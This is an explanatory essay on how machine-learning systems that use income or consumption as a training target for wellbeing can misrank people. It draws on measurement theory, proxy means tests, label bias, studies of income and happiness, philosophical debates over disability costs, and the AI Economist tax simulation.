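# Income as a Proxy for Wellbeing in Machine Learning: How Systems Built to Promote Equality Miss Their Target

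## What it means to use income as a proxy for wellbeing

A proxy is a measured variable that stands in for something important that nobody has measured. In machine learning, the proxy is often the training target, or label, which is the variable a model learns to predict or is rewarded for raising. Governments and aid agencies use such models to find people who need help, health systems use them to choose patients for extra care, and researchers have trained models to set taxes that reduce inequality. These models are meant to promote wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes, but their training target is usually money in some form: income, consumption, assets or spending.

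There are sensible reasons to use income as a proxy for wellbeing. Income is measured in standard units, tax offices and surveys already record it, and people who have very little of it are mostly badly off. But training fits a model only to its target, so where income and wellbeing differ, the model's predictions follow income.

### From a goal to a training target

Suppose a ministry wants to help the worst-off people in a country. Its analysts cannot fit a model to that goal directly. The ministry must first choose a concept of "worst-off", such as having a low standard of living, and then a measure it can record, such as last month's wages. Only then can its analysts fit a model that predicts the measure for people whose wages they do not know. The usual accuracy test in machine learning compares predicted wages with recorded ones, so it checks only this last step. A model can do very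 well on the test even if the ministry has chosen a bad measure.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses vocabulary from the quantitative social sciences. A "construct" is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly. A measurement model is a set of statistical assumptions that link the construct to something observable, and a measurement error model links that observable thing to the figure in the data. The paper's example for income is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. If s is status, i is true income and î is recorded income, the simplest choice is to assume that s = i and that î = i, so that s = î. This makes the large assumptions that status consists only of income and that the records are perfect.

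Income could be linked to status in other ways. Jacobs and Wallach give the example i = 4s², where status (s) grows with the square root of income (i), so doubling someone's income raises their status by about 41%. Income could also vary randomly around status. We can't tell which link is right from income data alone, because the data don't include status.

Either assumption can fail on its own. An artist with a fortune and a small income has a higher status than s = i implies, even if the income records are accurate. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case from Human Rights Watch in which the second assumption failed in Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall within one window, and the system would then treat £2,000 as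 the monthly wage and cut the benefit. Income was a suitable concept here, but the system measured it wrongly. Computing the same claimant's income with the window starting on different days, then comparing the results, would have been a simple way to catch the error.

Jacobs and Wallach see some value in income as a proxy. It distinguishes a chief executive from a barista, and it would reproduce the known link between low status and poor health, with exceptions such as wealthy students who have low incomes and good medical care. They expect it to work best at the top and bottom of the distribution. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) call a gap between the intended target and the actual one "target misalignment" in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They argue that designers should check for it before asking whether a model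 is fair.

### Income, consumption, wealth and wellbeing

"Money" can refer to income, wealth or consumption. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Framework for Statistics on the Distribution of Household Income, Consumption and Wealth* (2013) distinguishes the three. Income is the flow of resources that a person or household receives over a period. Wealth is the stock of what they own at one moment, minus debts if the figure is net. Consumption is the use of goods and services to meet needs, and both income and wealth can pay for it. A retired couple living on savings may have a low income but consume comfortably, while a family that has just borrowed heavily may consume well but owe more than it owns.

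The choice of economic measure can reverse a conclusion about inequality. Before the 2008 financial crisis, income inequality had risen in several rich countries, but consumption inequality had not risen as much. Some observers inferred that households' long-term incomes were not becoming more unequal. The OECD points out that many low- and middle-income households were in fact taking on debts they could not sustain.

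Wellbeing is broader than all three, and it has no agreed definition. The OECD counts material conditions as one part of it, alongside others such as health, safety and social connections. Another part is subjective wellbeing, which the OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being (2025 Update)* (2025) divide into life evaluation (how people judge their lives), affect (what they feel) and eudaimonia (whether what they do seems worthwhile). Studies that test a money measure have to choose an aspect of wellbeing to compare it with, such as life satisfaction, mental health or food security, and a measure that tracks one aspect well may track another poorly.

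Even if everyone agreed on how to measure wellbeing, the same income would give different people different amounts of it. The economist Amartya Sen made this point with the idea of capability, which is what a person is able to do and be. Someone who needs a wheelchair, for example, must spend more to get around as well as someone who does not, a common illustration that also appears in the OECD's 2013 framework. According to the framework, real income (income adjusted for prices) has nonetheless been the most commonly used proxy for wellbeing.

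### What a model learns from a proxy

The effect of training on a proxy can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let X stand for the traits on record about a person, such as age, region and the material of the roof. Let M be the money measure and W wellbeing. Many models learn by minimising squared error, the average of (M − prediction)². For people who share the same X the model must output a single number, c, and its expected squared error is

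E[(M − c)² | X] = Var(M | X) + (E[M | X] − c)².

The first term on the right is the spread of M among people with those traits, which does not depend on c. The second is zero when c equals E[M | X], the average of M for people with traits X. With enough data, a flexible enough model learns that average.

Now suppose that the measure rises with wellbeing along a straight line, plus an error: M = a + bW + e, with b positive. Averaging both sides over people with the same traits gives

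E[M | X] = a + b·E[W | X] + E[e | X].

In the best case for money as a training target, the average error E[e | X] is the same for every set of traits X, although individual errors may be large. The average error then shifts all predictions by the same constant, so ranking people by predicted money also ranks them by expected wellbeing, even though the model has never had any data on wellbeing.

When the average error varies with X, the ranking can reverse. For example, expected wellbeing might be 50 on some scale in a village and 45 in a city district, with a = 0 and b = 1. The villagers grow much of their food, so a survey that counts only purchases puts their consumption 10 points too low. The model then predicts 40 for the village and 45 for the district, and a programme for the worst-off goes to the village instead of the district. A larger survey of the same kind would only make these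 two estimates more precise.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, examine this problem in linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of traits. Regression on the proxy gives accurate results if the average measurement error does not depend on the traits. If the error is correlated with a trait, the prediction errors will generally be correlated with it too. In their diabetes example, a survey records diagnoses, but uninsured people with the disease are less likely to have been diagnosed, so a model trained on diagnoses underestimates uninsured people's risk. Researchers call this label bias, and correcting it requires outside knowledge of how the measurement error arises.

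Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding a trait to a model can improve its prediction of a proxy but worsen its prediction of the outcome the proxy stands for. They use arrests as a proxy for crime. Of two people with identical arrest records, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet adding neighbourhood to the model raises that person's predicted arrests. They conclude that designers should leave out a trait if, with the other traits held fixed, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, the usual advice to include every available trait holds.

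Disability could easily meet that condition for exclusion in a model of consumption. Paid care counts as spending, so with other traits held fixed, a disabled person may have higher recorded consumption and a harder life. A model that included disability would then give that person lower priority for aid. Leaving disability out also has a drawback. If disabled people are spread evenly across all the other traits, the average error is constant and the ranking of groups is correct, but disabled people get the same score as everyone else in their group.

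It also matters whether wellbeing rises in a straight line with income. Suppose instead that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, so that wellbeing follows the logarithm of income. In one village everyone has an income of 100. In another, half the people have 10 and half have 250. The second village has a higher average income (130 against 100) but a lower average natural logarithm of income (3.91 against 4.61), because dropping from 100 to 10 lowers the logarithm more than rising from 100 to 250 raises it. A model trained on income would therefore rank the second village as better off, while a model trained on log income would rank it as worse off.

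### Equal incomes and unequal lives

Some systems have equality itself as the goal, and for these the measure is usually the Gini index. To compute it, take the difference between every pair of people, average those differences, and divide by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ),

where n is the number of people, μ is their mean and the sums run over every ordered pair, including each person paired with themselves. For three people with incomes of 10, 20 and 30, the differences are 10, 10 and 20. Each occurs twice, once in either order, so the sum is 80. The mean is 20, the denominator is 2 × 9 × 20 = 360, and the index is 80/360, or about 0.22. If all three had 20 it would be 0. If one had 60 and the others nothing it would be 240/360, or 0.67, which is the maximum for three people; the maximum gets close to 1 only in a large population. Incomes of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.22 again, because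 the index responds to shares and ignores how much there is to share.

The Gini index measures inequality in whatever quantity the designer chooses. If two people each receive 2,000 a month, the index of their incomes is 0, which means perfect equality. But if one of them must spend 800 on care for a disability, they have 2,000 and 1,200 left to live on, and the index of those amounts is 0.125. Transferring 400 to the person who needs care would leave both with 1,600 after the cost of that care, but it would change their incomes to 1,600 and 2,400 and raise the income index from 0 to 0.1. A system rewarded for equal incomes would therefore lose reward for a transfer that gives both people the same amount to live on.

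The 40% is high but realistic. For adults aged 50 to 65 in 15 European countries, *Estimating the extra costs of disability* puts the extra cost at around 44% of income in households where an adult reports a work-related disability, and at 30% where an adult receives disability benefits. It compares the incomes that households with and without a disabled adult need for the same standard of living. A literature review described in The Conversation's *The hidden extra costs of living with a disability* found extra costs ranging from 12% of income in Vietnam to 40% for elderly households in Ireland. The low figure for Vietnam may partly reflect unmet need, because the method infers costs from differences in what households own, and people who cannot afford care, or cannot find any to buy, do not spend money on it.

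### How a proxy means test works

In countries where most people work informally, a government cannot look up what its citizens earn. Many governments instead use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption or income from traits an interviewer can see or easily check. *Key Elements for PMT Methods*, part of a World Bank book on targeting, traces the practice to Chile in the early 1980s. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) notes that Colombia's Sisbén registry and Pakistan's BISP programme use such tests.

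Building a proxy means test starts with a survey of a few thousand households that records their consumption in detail, along with their traits. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) gives a typical specification, with data on 4,694 Ethiopian households from 2015. The target is the logarithm of total household consumption. The 54 traits include whether the household owns a radio or a bed, the number of rooms, the roof and floor materials, the cooking fuel, the number of children, the household head's schooling and the region. A regression then finds the trait weights that best reproduce log consumption in the survey.

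The programme then collects the same traits, but not consumption, from every applicant. In an invented example, the formula starts at 7.0, adds 0.4 for a refrigerator and 0.3 for a cement floor, and subtracts 0.1 for each member of the household. A family of six with a cement floor and no refrigerator scores 7.0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 6.7, which corresponds to consumption of about 810. If the benefit goes to households scoring below 6.8, this family qualifies, but buying a refrigerator would raise its score to 7.1 and make it ineligible.

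*A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2016) measured how well such formulas perform in nine African countries. On average, the traits accounted for 53% of the variation in log consumption (an R² of 0.53), ranging from 32% in Ethiopia to 64% in Burkina Faso. With the poverty line set so that a fifth of people were poor, the standard test missed 81% of the poor on average (exclusion error), and 48% of those it selected were not poor (inclusion error). Yamin, citing the version published in 2018, gives an exclusion error of 72% and an inclusion error of 37%. On either set of figures, the test screens out many people who are not poor but also misses most of the poor.

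Part of the reason is the averaging described above. Predictions from a regression bunch towards the middle, so the formula overestimates the consumption of the poorest. In Mali it predicted that nobody fell below the line. A programme can get round this by taking the lowest-scoring 20%, whatever their predicted consumption. The two error rates are then equal, since each poor person left out is replaced by somebody who is not poor.

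All these figures measure errors in estimating consumption. Brown and colleagues accept consumption as an adequate measure of welfare for the purpose of their tests, so the 81% reflects only errors in predicting consumption from household traits. No accuracy figure for a proxy means test includes any further gap between consumption and wellbeing. The scores can also miss recent changes, since a family that has just lost its harvest still has its cement floor. The formulas also rely on older data. For one widely used scorecard, the Progress out of Poverty Index, Brown and colleagues found that an average of 3.9 years passed between a country's survey and the release of the formula.

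### Six sources of error

The same few problems come up again and again when researchers check a money measure against the purpose it serves:

1. The measure omits a part of wellbeing, such as health, safety or the cost of living with a disability.
2. The error differs between groups, so that the measure runs too low for some kinds of people and too high for others.
3. Designers assume the wrong shape for the relation, for instance a straight line where an extra 100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one.
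4. A household total takes the place of each person's share, which hides a hungry child in a family that has enough on paper.
5. A level takes the place of a change: the model predicts how badly off people are, while the programme wants to know whom its help would improve most.
6. People adapt to the measure once something they want depends on it, which weakens its link to the goal.

Even a programme that measures wellbeing perfectly can fail to do the most good with its money if it assumes that the neediest people gain the most from help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write Y(0) for a person's outcome without help and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Targeting by need selects people on E[Y(0) | X], their expected outcome without help given their observed characteristics X. Targeting by treatment effect selects them on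 E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected change that the help causes. If a grant would raise one person's outcome from 20 to 25 and another's from 40 to 55, targeting by need favours the first person, while targeting by effect favours the second, who gains more. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to put the neediest first.

The sixth is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Jacobs and Wallach describe it in American schools, where districts scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results and some teachers responded by teaching to the test. Applicants could similarly game a proxy means test by hiding a motorbike or putting off mending a roof, and so could the local officials who fill in the forms. Some governments keep the traits and weights secret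 for this reason, but that also makes it harder for people to understand how beneficiaries are chosen. Brown and colleagues quote fieldwork on a Nicaraguan programme in which people explained the choice by anything from a lottery to divine intervention.

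## How closely income follows wellbeing

How closely income follows wellbeing limits how useful it can be as a training target. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in rich countries that ask people about their income and either how satisfied they are with life or how they feel. Both kinds of answer improve with income, but researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether feelings stop improving once people are well off.

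### The dispute over a plateau

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents from 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). They also answered yes or no to questions about their emotional wellbeing the previous day, such as whether they had felt happiness, worry or sadness. The average ladder score rose steadily with the logarithm of income. It was 0.23 higher in households on $90,000 to $120,000 than in those on $60,000 to $90,000, and another 0.23 higher above $120,000. Emotional wellbeing also improved with income, but hardly differed between the top two income groups. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that it stops rising at about $75,000 a year.

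Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed US adults on their smartphones at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1.7 million reports, average feeling rose linearly with log income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. Killingsworth suspected that yes-or-no questions had produced the earlier plateau. Over 70% of responses from the lowest income group were already at the highest possible level of positive feeling, which left richer people little room to score higher. On the continuous scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the top. The participants were not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched the national distribution.

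The two sides then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked at the whole spread of happiness at each income instead of the average alone. At the 15th percentile, which marks off the least happy 15% of people at a given income, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 (a slope of 1.90) but not significantly above it (0.34). At the median, happiness kept rising, and at the 85th percentile it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The researchers suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Most people gave the happiest possible answers in the Gallup survey, so its questions in effect measured unhappiness, and the plateau found with them applied to unhappy people.

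Even this settlement is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data, the evidence for flattening was weak, and any flattening came only after $200,000, where there are few observations. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reports evidence of a plateau at around $200,000. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, make the more basic objection that the reanalysis compares different people at one time and adjusts for nothing else about them, so it cannot show what more money would do for an unhappy person. Good health, for example, could raise both income and happiness. Randomised trials of cash aid,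 such as one in Togo that measured mental health, are better suited to showing the effect of more money.

The plateau hardly matters for choosing who gets aid. Every disputed threshold is far above the income of anyone a poverty programme would consider, and below those thresholds all the studies find that people with more money feel better on average.

### What an extra 100 dollars is worth

The logarithm matters more. If wellbeing W rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income Y, then

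W = α + β ln Y,

and one more dollar adds about β/Y. The gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has. Take two people with incomes of $10,000 and $100,000, and give each of them $100:

- at $10,000, W rises by β × ln(10,100 / 10,000) = 0.00995β;
- at $100,000, W rises by β × ln(100,100 / 100,000) = 0.00100β.

The same $100 adds ten times as much to the poorer person's wellbeing. Moving $100 from the richer person to the poorer one would raise total wellbeing if the relation between income and wellbeing is causal and has the same shape for both. Equal proportional differences in income correspond to equal differences in wellbeing. In Killingsworth's example, households on $20,000 and $60,000 differ in wellbeing as much as households on $60,000 and $180,000.

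A model trained to predict income in dollars incurs the same penalty for a $1,000 error at any income. On a logarithmic scale, overestimating an income of $5,000 by $1,000 is an error of 0.18, while the same mistake at $100,000 is an error of 0.01. Training on log income or log consumption, as designers of proxy means tests commonly do, therefore penalizes a given dollar error more heavily at low incomes, where it matters more to someone's life. This accounts for the shape of the relation between income and wellbeing, but not for health, disability or anything else that income omits.

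### How much income explains

Average wellbeing can rise steadily with income even when people with the same income differ widely. In Killingsworth's data, log income had a correlation of 0.17 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with momentary feeling. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that income accounted for, which was about 3% for life satisfaction and under 1% for momentary feeling. Killingsworth and colleagues note that median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale. That is roughly 1.2 points for each doubling of income.

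Other circumstances can matter as much as income or more. In Kahneman and Deaton's regressions, membership in the higher-income group, which had roughly four times the income of the rest, went with a ladder score 0.64 higher. Having a headache the day before had a smaller effect on the ladder score, but it went with a fall in positive feelings more than four times as large as the gain from higher income. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of headaches, because the survey asked about headaches and feelings on the same day.

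*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) tested how well any model could predict life satisfaction from survey data. The researchers used representative surveys from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, with more than a million respondents between 2010 and 2018. A standard set of variables included log household income, age, sex, health, marital status, employment and home ownership. An extended set used almost everything else in each survey except direct measures of subjective wellbeing and mental health, which came to 67 variables in the American data and about 450 in each of the others. The researchers fitted linear regressions and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tested every model on the 20% of respondents held back from training.

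| Survey | Standard traits, linear regression (R²) | Standard traits, gradient boosting (R²) | Extended traits, gradient boosting (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| United Kingdom | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| United States | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Income and all the other standard traits together explain between 10% and 14% of the variation in wellbeing. Using a more flexible algorithm barely raises this figure, but adding several hundred more questions roughly doubles it.

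In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues (2022) shuffled incomes among respondents and recorded how far R² fell. With the standard traits, it fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in the American data and by 0.01 to 0.02 in the British data. These falls give a rough idea of income's own contribution, but they overstate it. In a linear model with uncorrelated traits, shuffling a trait lowers R² by twice what the trait contributed, because the model loses the right value and also uses a wrong one. Halving the American figures gives about 3%, in line with Killingsworth's correlation, and halving the British ones gives less than 1%. The German falls, at 0.10 to 0.14, are about as large as the model's whole R², and those for age and doctor visits are nearly as large, so they are hard to interpret as shares of any total.

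Part of the unexplained variation is noise in the answers. When people answer a life satisfaction question twice, their answers have a correlation of about 0.59, which Oparina and colleagues treat as the highest R² any model could reach. By that measure, 3% of the total variation is about 5% of the variation a model could explain.

Income can still be a good proxy when R² is low, because errors unrelated to the traits a model uses don't change how it ranks groups. But some of the errors are related to those traits. Removing health from the American linear model lowered R² from 0.122 to 0.093, so health adds about as much to the prediction as income seems to. A programme that ranks people by income alone will tend to rate ill people as better off than they are.

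The estimates also come from rich countries, and Killingsworth's main sample excluded households with less than $10,000 a year. Oparina and colleagues leave open whether their results hold where material needs are more acute, and income may well matter more there. Even in the United States, Kahneman and Deaton found that poverty makes other troubles hurt more. Among people with at least $3,000 a month, 38% of those with a headache reported sadness or worry, compared with 19% of those without one. Among people with less than $1,000 a month, the figures were 70% and 38%.

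### Averages and individuals

The relation looks much stronger between countries. Kahneman and Deaton note that each doubling of national income per person goes with a similar rise in average life evaluation in rich and poor countries. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, finds that higher national income goes with better feelings and higher life satisfaction, both between countries and within them over time.

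Much of the difference in strength comes from averaging. Suppose that ladder scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 among people with the same income, and that people with four times the income score 0.64 higher on average. If two people are picked at random, one with four times the other's income, the richer person will have the higher score only about 59% of the time. In averages of 1,000 people at each income, chance differences between people largely cancel out. Each average then has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the richer group will almost always have the higher average. Killingsworth's results contain both patterns. Average feeling by income band lies almost exactly on a straight line against log income, while the correlation among individuals is 0.09.

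Richer countries also tend to have better hospitals and safer roads, which improve residents' lives whatever they earn, so the increase in wellbeing with income across countries need not match what one household would gain from a raise. Income is therefore much more reliable for ranking countries than for choosing between two families on the same street, as most aid programmes must do.

### Equal resources and unequal needs

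These studies all use what people report about their lives to judge income. Sen, the economist who developed the idea of capability, rejected both income and satisfaction as the basis for comparing people. In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), he asked what egalitarians should want to make equal and tested the leading answers on the case of a disabled person.

Utilitarians want to maximise total utility, meaning satisfaction or the fulfilment of desires. If a disability halves the utility someone gets from any income, utilitarians will give that person less money, because it adds more utility elsewhere. With logarithmic utility and $3,000 to divide between two people, total utility is highest when the disabled person gets $1,000 and the other gets $2,000. The argument that money does more for the poor therefore depends on everyone getting the same utility from the same income.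 Equalising utility would favour the disabled person, but only if they were less satisfied. Sen imagined someone with a severe disability and a cheerful disposition, who would get nothing extra under this rule. The same objection applies to a model trained on life satisfaction, since people who have learned to expect little may be satisfied despite hardship.

Sen also criticised the philosopher John Rawls, who compared people by "primary goods", which are useful whatever a person's aims and include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Under this approach, a disabled person with an average supply of these goods has no special claim. Sen thought this put too much weight on goods and too little on what goods do for people. Disability is the clearest case, but needs also vary with health, body size, location and climate, according to a summary of Sen's lecture. Sen proposed equalising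 basic capabilities instead, such as being able to move about, get enough nourishment and take part in the life of the community.

Rawls and his defenders replied that officials can establish who has which primary goods without inquiring into private lives, and that a resource standard leaves people responsible for their own aims, so nobody can claim more money by acquiring expensive tastes. Rawls had also set severe disability aside at first, to work out principles for people with capacities in the normal range. Thomas Pogge later added that a capability standard requires a society to rank some people's natural endowments as inferior before it can compensate them. In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities* (online 2016), G. A. Cohen criticised both Rawls and Sen. One of his objections to Sen was that goods also benefit people who do nothing with them, as food nourishes a baby.

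The most developed case for resources is Ronald Dworkin's, which counts a person's physical and mental powers among their resources. Dworkin asked how much insurance people would buy if they all had the same money and the same risk of disability. In his view, a society owes its disabled members that much cover, funded by taxes in place of premiums. Suppose everyone receives 2,000 a month, one person in twenty needs care costing 800, and people would choose full cover. The fair premium is 40. Everyone pays it, those who need care receive 800, and each person has 1,960 left after care. But recorded income is 2,760 for those who need care and 1,960 for everyone else.

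Even Dworkin, the strongest defender of equal resources, would not aim for equal incomes. He and Sen disagree about where compensation should stop. Dworkin would stop at the insurance cover that people would have bought, even if a disabled person can then do much less than others, while Sen would also count the remaining shortfall. Both views imply that anyone using income as a training target needs to adjust it for the costs of disability before ranking people by it.

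### Hunger in better-off households

Income and consumption are usually recorded for a whole household, even when they are used to judge each member's wellbeing. Analysts typically divide the household's total by its number of members, or by an adjusted number that allows for shared costs, which assumes that everyone gets a fair share. Suppose a family of four consumes 100 in total and the poverty line is 20 per person. Dividing by four gives 25 each, so nobody counts as poor. But if the real shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10, one member lives at half the poverty line.

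Surveys rarely record what each person in a household eats, but they record people's height and weight. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), in *Are Poor Individuals Mainly Found in Poor Households?*, used such data from 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. About three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and around half lived outside the poorest 40%.

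If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, and households at every wealth level had the same number of women and children, 80% of cases would fall outside the poorest fifth of households and 60% outside the poorest two-fifths. The actual shares are lower, so poorer households have more than their share of undernourished people, but the excess is modest. A programme that identified the poorest fifth of households perfectly would still miss about three-quarters of undernourished women and children. A proxy means test would add prediction errors to this.

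Besides unequal sharing, Brown and colleagues point to common health risks. A child with repeated infections can be underweight even if the family has plenty of food. They also find that in countries with more undernutrition, a larger share of undernourished people tends to live in households that are not poor. Where hunger is widespread, households outside the poorest fifth may still be very poor. A better measure of household consumption would not solve any of these problems, although in the hungriest countries a programme could reach more undernourished people by covering more households.

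### The case for income

Alternatives to income also have errors, and these are often harder to detect. Kahneman and Deaton could check the incomes in their survey against Census Bureau data. Across congressional districts, average log income in the survey had a correlation of 0.961 with the log of the Census Bureau's median income. Researchers have no equivalent record for checking how satisfied people say they are. Two people who both rate their satisfaction as 7 may mean different things, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The dispute over the plateau arose from a wellbeing measure that could not distinguish between degrees of happiness.

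Self-reports would also be an unreliable basis for handing out money. If a ministry gave grants to the people who reported the lowest satisfaction, applicants would have a reason to understate theirs, and officials could not prove them wrong. People hide income too, but an employer or a bank usually has a record of wages.

A government can also transfer income from one person to another, which it cannot do with health or contentment. Killingsworth's results give some reason to think the money would help with things that matter. Trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38% of the relation between income and momentary feeling, and a sense of control over one's life accounted for 74%. The two factors overlap, and neither percentage proves causation, but a cash grant could plausibly make bills easier to pay and increase people's sense of control.

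The advantage of being able to check income depends on having records and on people being willing to answer. About 24% of Kahneman and Deaton's initial observations had no income figure, and removing implausible reports brought the total loss to 28.4% of the sample. The Census Bureau had to fill in incomes for 27.5% of households in its 2008 survey. Records are scarcest in the countries that rely on proxy means tests.

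## A simulated tax planner rewarded for equal incomes

Surveys can only estimate how far income departs from wellbeing, because nobody knows exactly how well a respondent's life is going. In a simulation, the designers define each person's wellbeing with a formula, so anyone can compare it with what they rewarded a model for. The best-known case is the AI Economist, a system for designing income taxes that came mainly from the software company Salesforce. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Economist* (2020) and reported a larger set of experiments in *The AI Economist* (2021). They wanted taxes that would reduce inequality without discouraging work. The simulated workers dislike effort, but the tax planner's main reward depends only on their money.

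### Coins, houses and effort

The economy is a game on a square grid. Four agents (ten in the larger versions) walk around, gather wood and stone, and trade them for coins. An agent can turn one unit of wood and one of stone into a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its skill. Agents start in different places, some far from the materials. These differences in skill and position create the inequality that the taxes are meant to reduce.

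Each run has 1,000 time steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the same rates apply to every agent. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the agents.

An agent with C coins that has done L units of labour has the utility

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where η controls how quickly extra coins lose value. Zheng and colleagues set η at 0.23. An extra coin then adds about C^(−0.23), so it is worth 1.7 times as much to an agent with 10 coins as to one with 100. If utility followed the logarithm of money, as life satisfaction roughly does in surveys, it would be worth ten times as much. Labour costs 0.21 for each move or act of gathering, 0.05 for a trade and 2.1 for building a house.

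Taxes can discourage work because labour lowers an agent's utility. Suppose an agent has 100 coins and the materials for a house that pays 12. Without tax, the 12 coins add about 4.1 to its utility and the labour lowers it by 2.1, so the agent builds. With a 70% tax on the payment, the agent keeps 3.6 coins and gets back a quarter of the other 8.4 when the four agents share the revenue. The resulting 5.7 coins add slightly less than 2.0 to its utility, which is less than the 2.1 it loses through labour, so it doesn't build.

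### Learning on two levels

Both the agents and the planner are neural networks that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. At each step, an agent's reward is the change in its own utility, and the planner's reward is the change in a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's situation into one number. The planner receives data on market prices and on the agents' coins, goods and incomes, but not on their skills.

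Training the planner and the agents together is unstable, because whenever the planner changes the rates, the agents' best behaviour changes, which in turn changes what the rates achieve. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training. The agents first practised without taxes, and the penalty for labour rose gradually, because agents penalised for every move before they have learned to earn anything may settle on doing nothing. The agents then faced largely random taxes, initially capped at 10%, so that they learned to respond to many different rates. In the last phase, which lasted for most of a billion training steps, the planner optimised the rates while the agents kept adapting.

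The planner tries each tax on agents that have learned to respond to it in their own interest. This avoids the common mistake in tax forecasts of assuming that people will earn the same amount when rates change.

### A reward made only of coin

The planner's main reward is equality multiplied by productivity:

equality = 1 − G × N/(N − 1)

productivity = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N

Here G is the Gini index of the agents' coins and N is the number of agents. With four agents, the Gini index can't exceed 0.75, so multiplying it by 4/3 makes the equality score run from 0 to 1.

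Multiplying the two parts together gives a simpler expression. If the four agents are numbered from poorest to richest, the reward is

2C₁ + (4/3)C₂ + (2/3)C₃ + 0 × C₄.

One more coin for the poorest agent adds 2 to the reward, and one more for the richest adds nothing, as long as the agents' income ranking stays the same. The richest agent's earnings therefore raise the reward only as far as they are taxed and redistributed to other agents. The reward formula does not include labour.

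Suppose two agents have 100 coins each, but one has done 10 units of labour and the other 40. Each agent's coins are worth 43.7 to them, and subtracting labour leaves utilities of 33.7 and 3.7. Because they have equal coins, the equality score is 1, its maximum, and multiplying it by the total of 200 coins gives a reward of 200. Applying the same equality formula to their utilities would give about 0.2. If both agents had to work twice as hard for the same coins, their utilities would fall to 23.7 and −36.3, but the reward would still be 200. Moving about 43 coins to the harder-working agent would make the original utilities equal, but it would cut the reward to 114.

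Labour affects the reward only indirectly. Agents work less when taxes take too much of what they earn, which lowers total coin and the planner's reward. This limits how much the planner can tax, but the reward never counts effort itself as a loss to the agents. A change that made everyone work twice as hard for 1% more coin would raise the reward by 1%.

The equality reward could have included labour, because the simulator records every agent's labour exactly. Zheng and colleagues used those records in the other reward they tested. The planner in the 2020 version had no data on labour, much as a real tax office has records of income and none of effort. This doesn't justify leaving labour out of the reward, because a designer chooses what a planner is rewarded for separately from what it can observe.

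### Counting labour, but weighting by coin

The alternative reward is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities,

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_N u_N,

in which each weight is proportional to 1/C and the weights add up to 1. Labour now counts. The two agents with 100 coins each get weights of one half, so the reward is (33.7 + 3.7)/2 = 18.7, and doubling their labour reduces it to −6.3.

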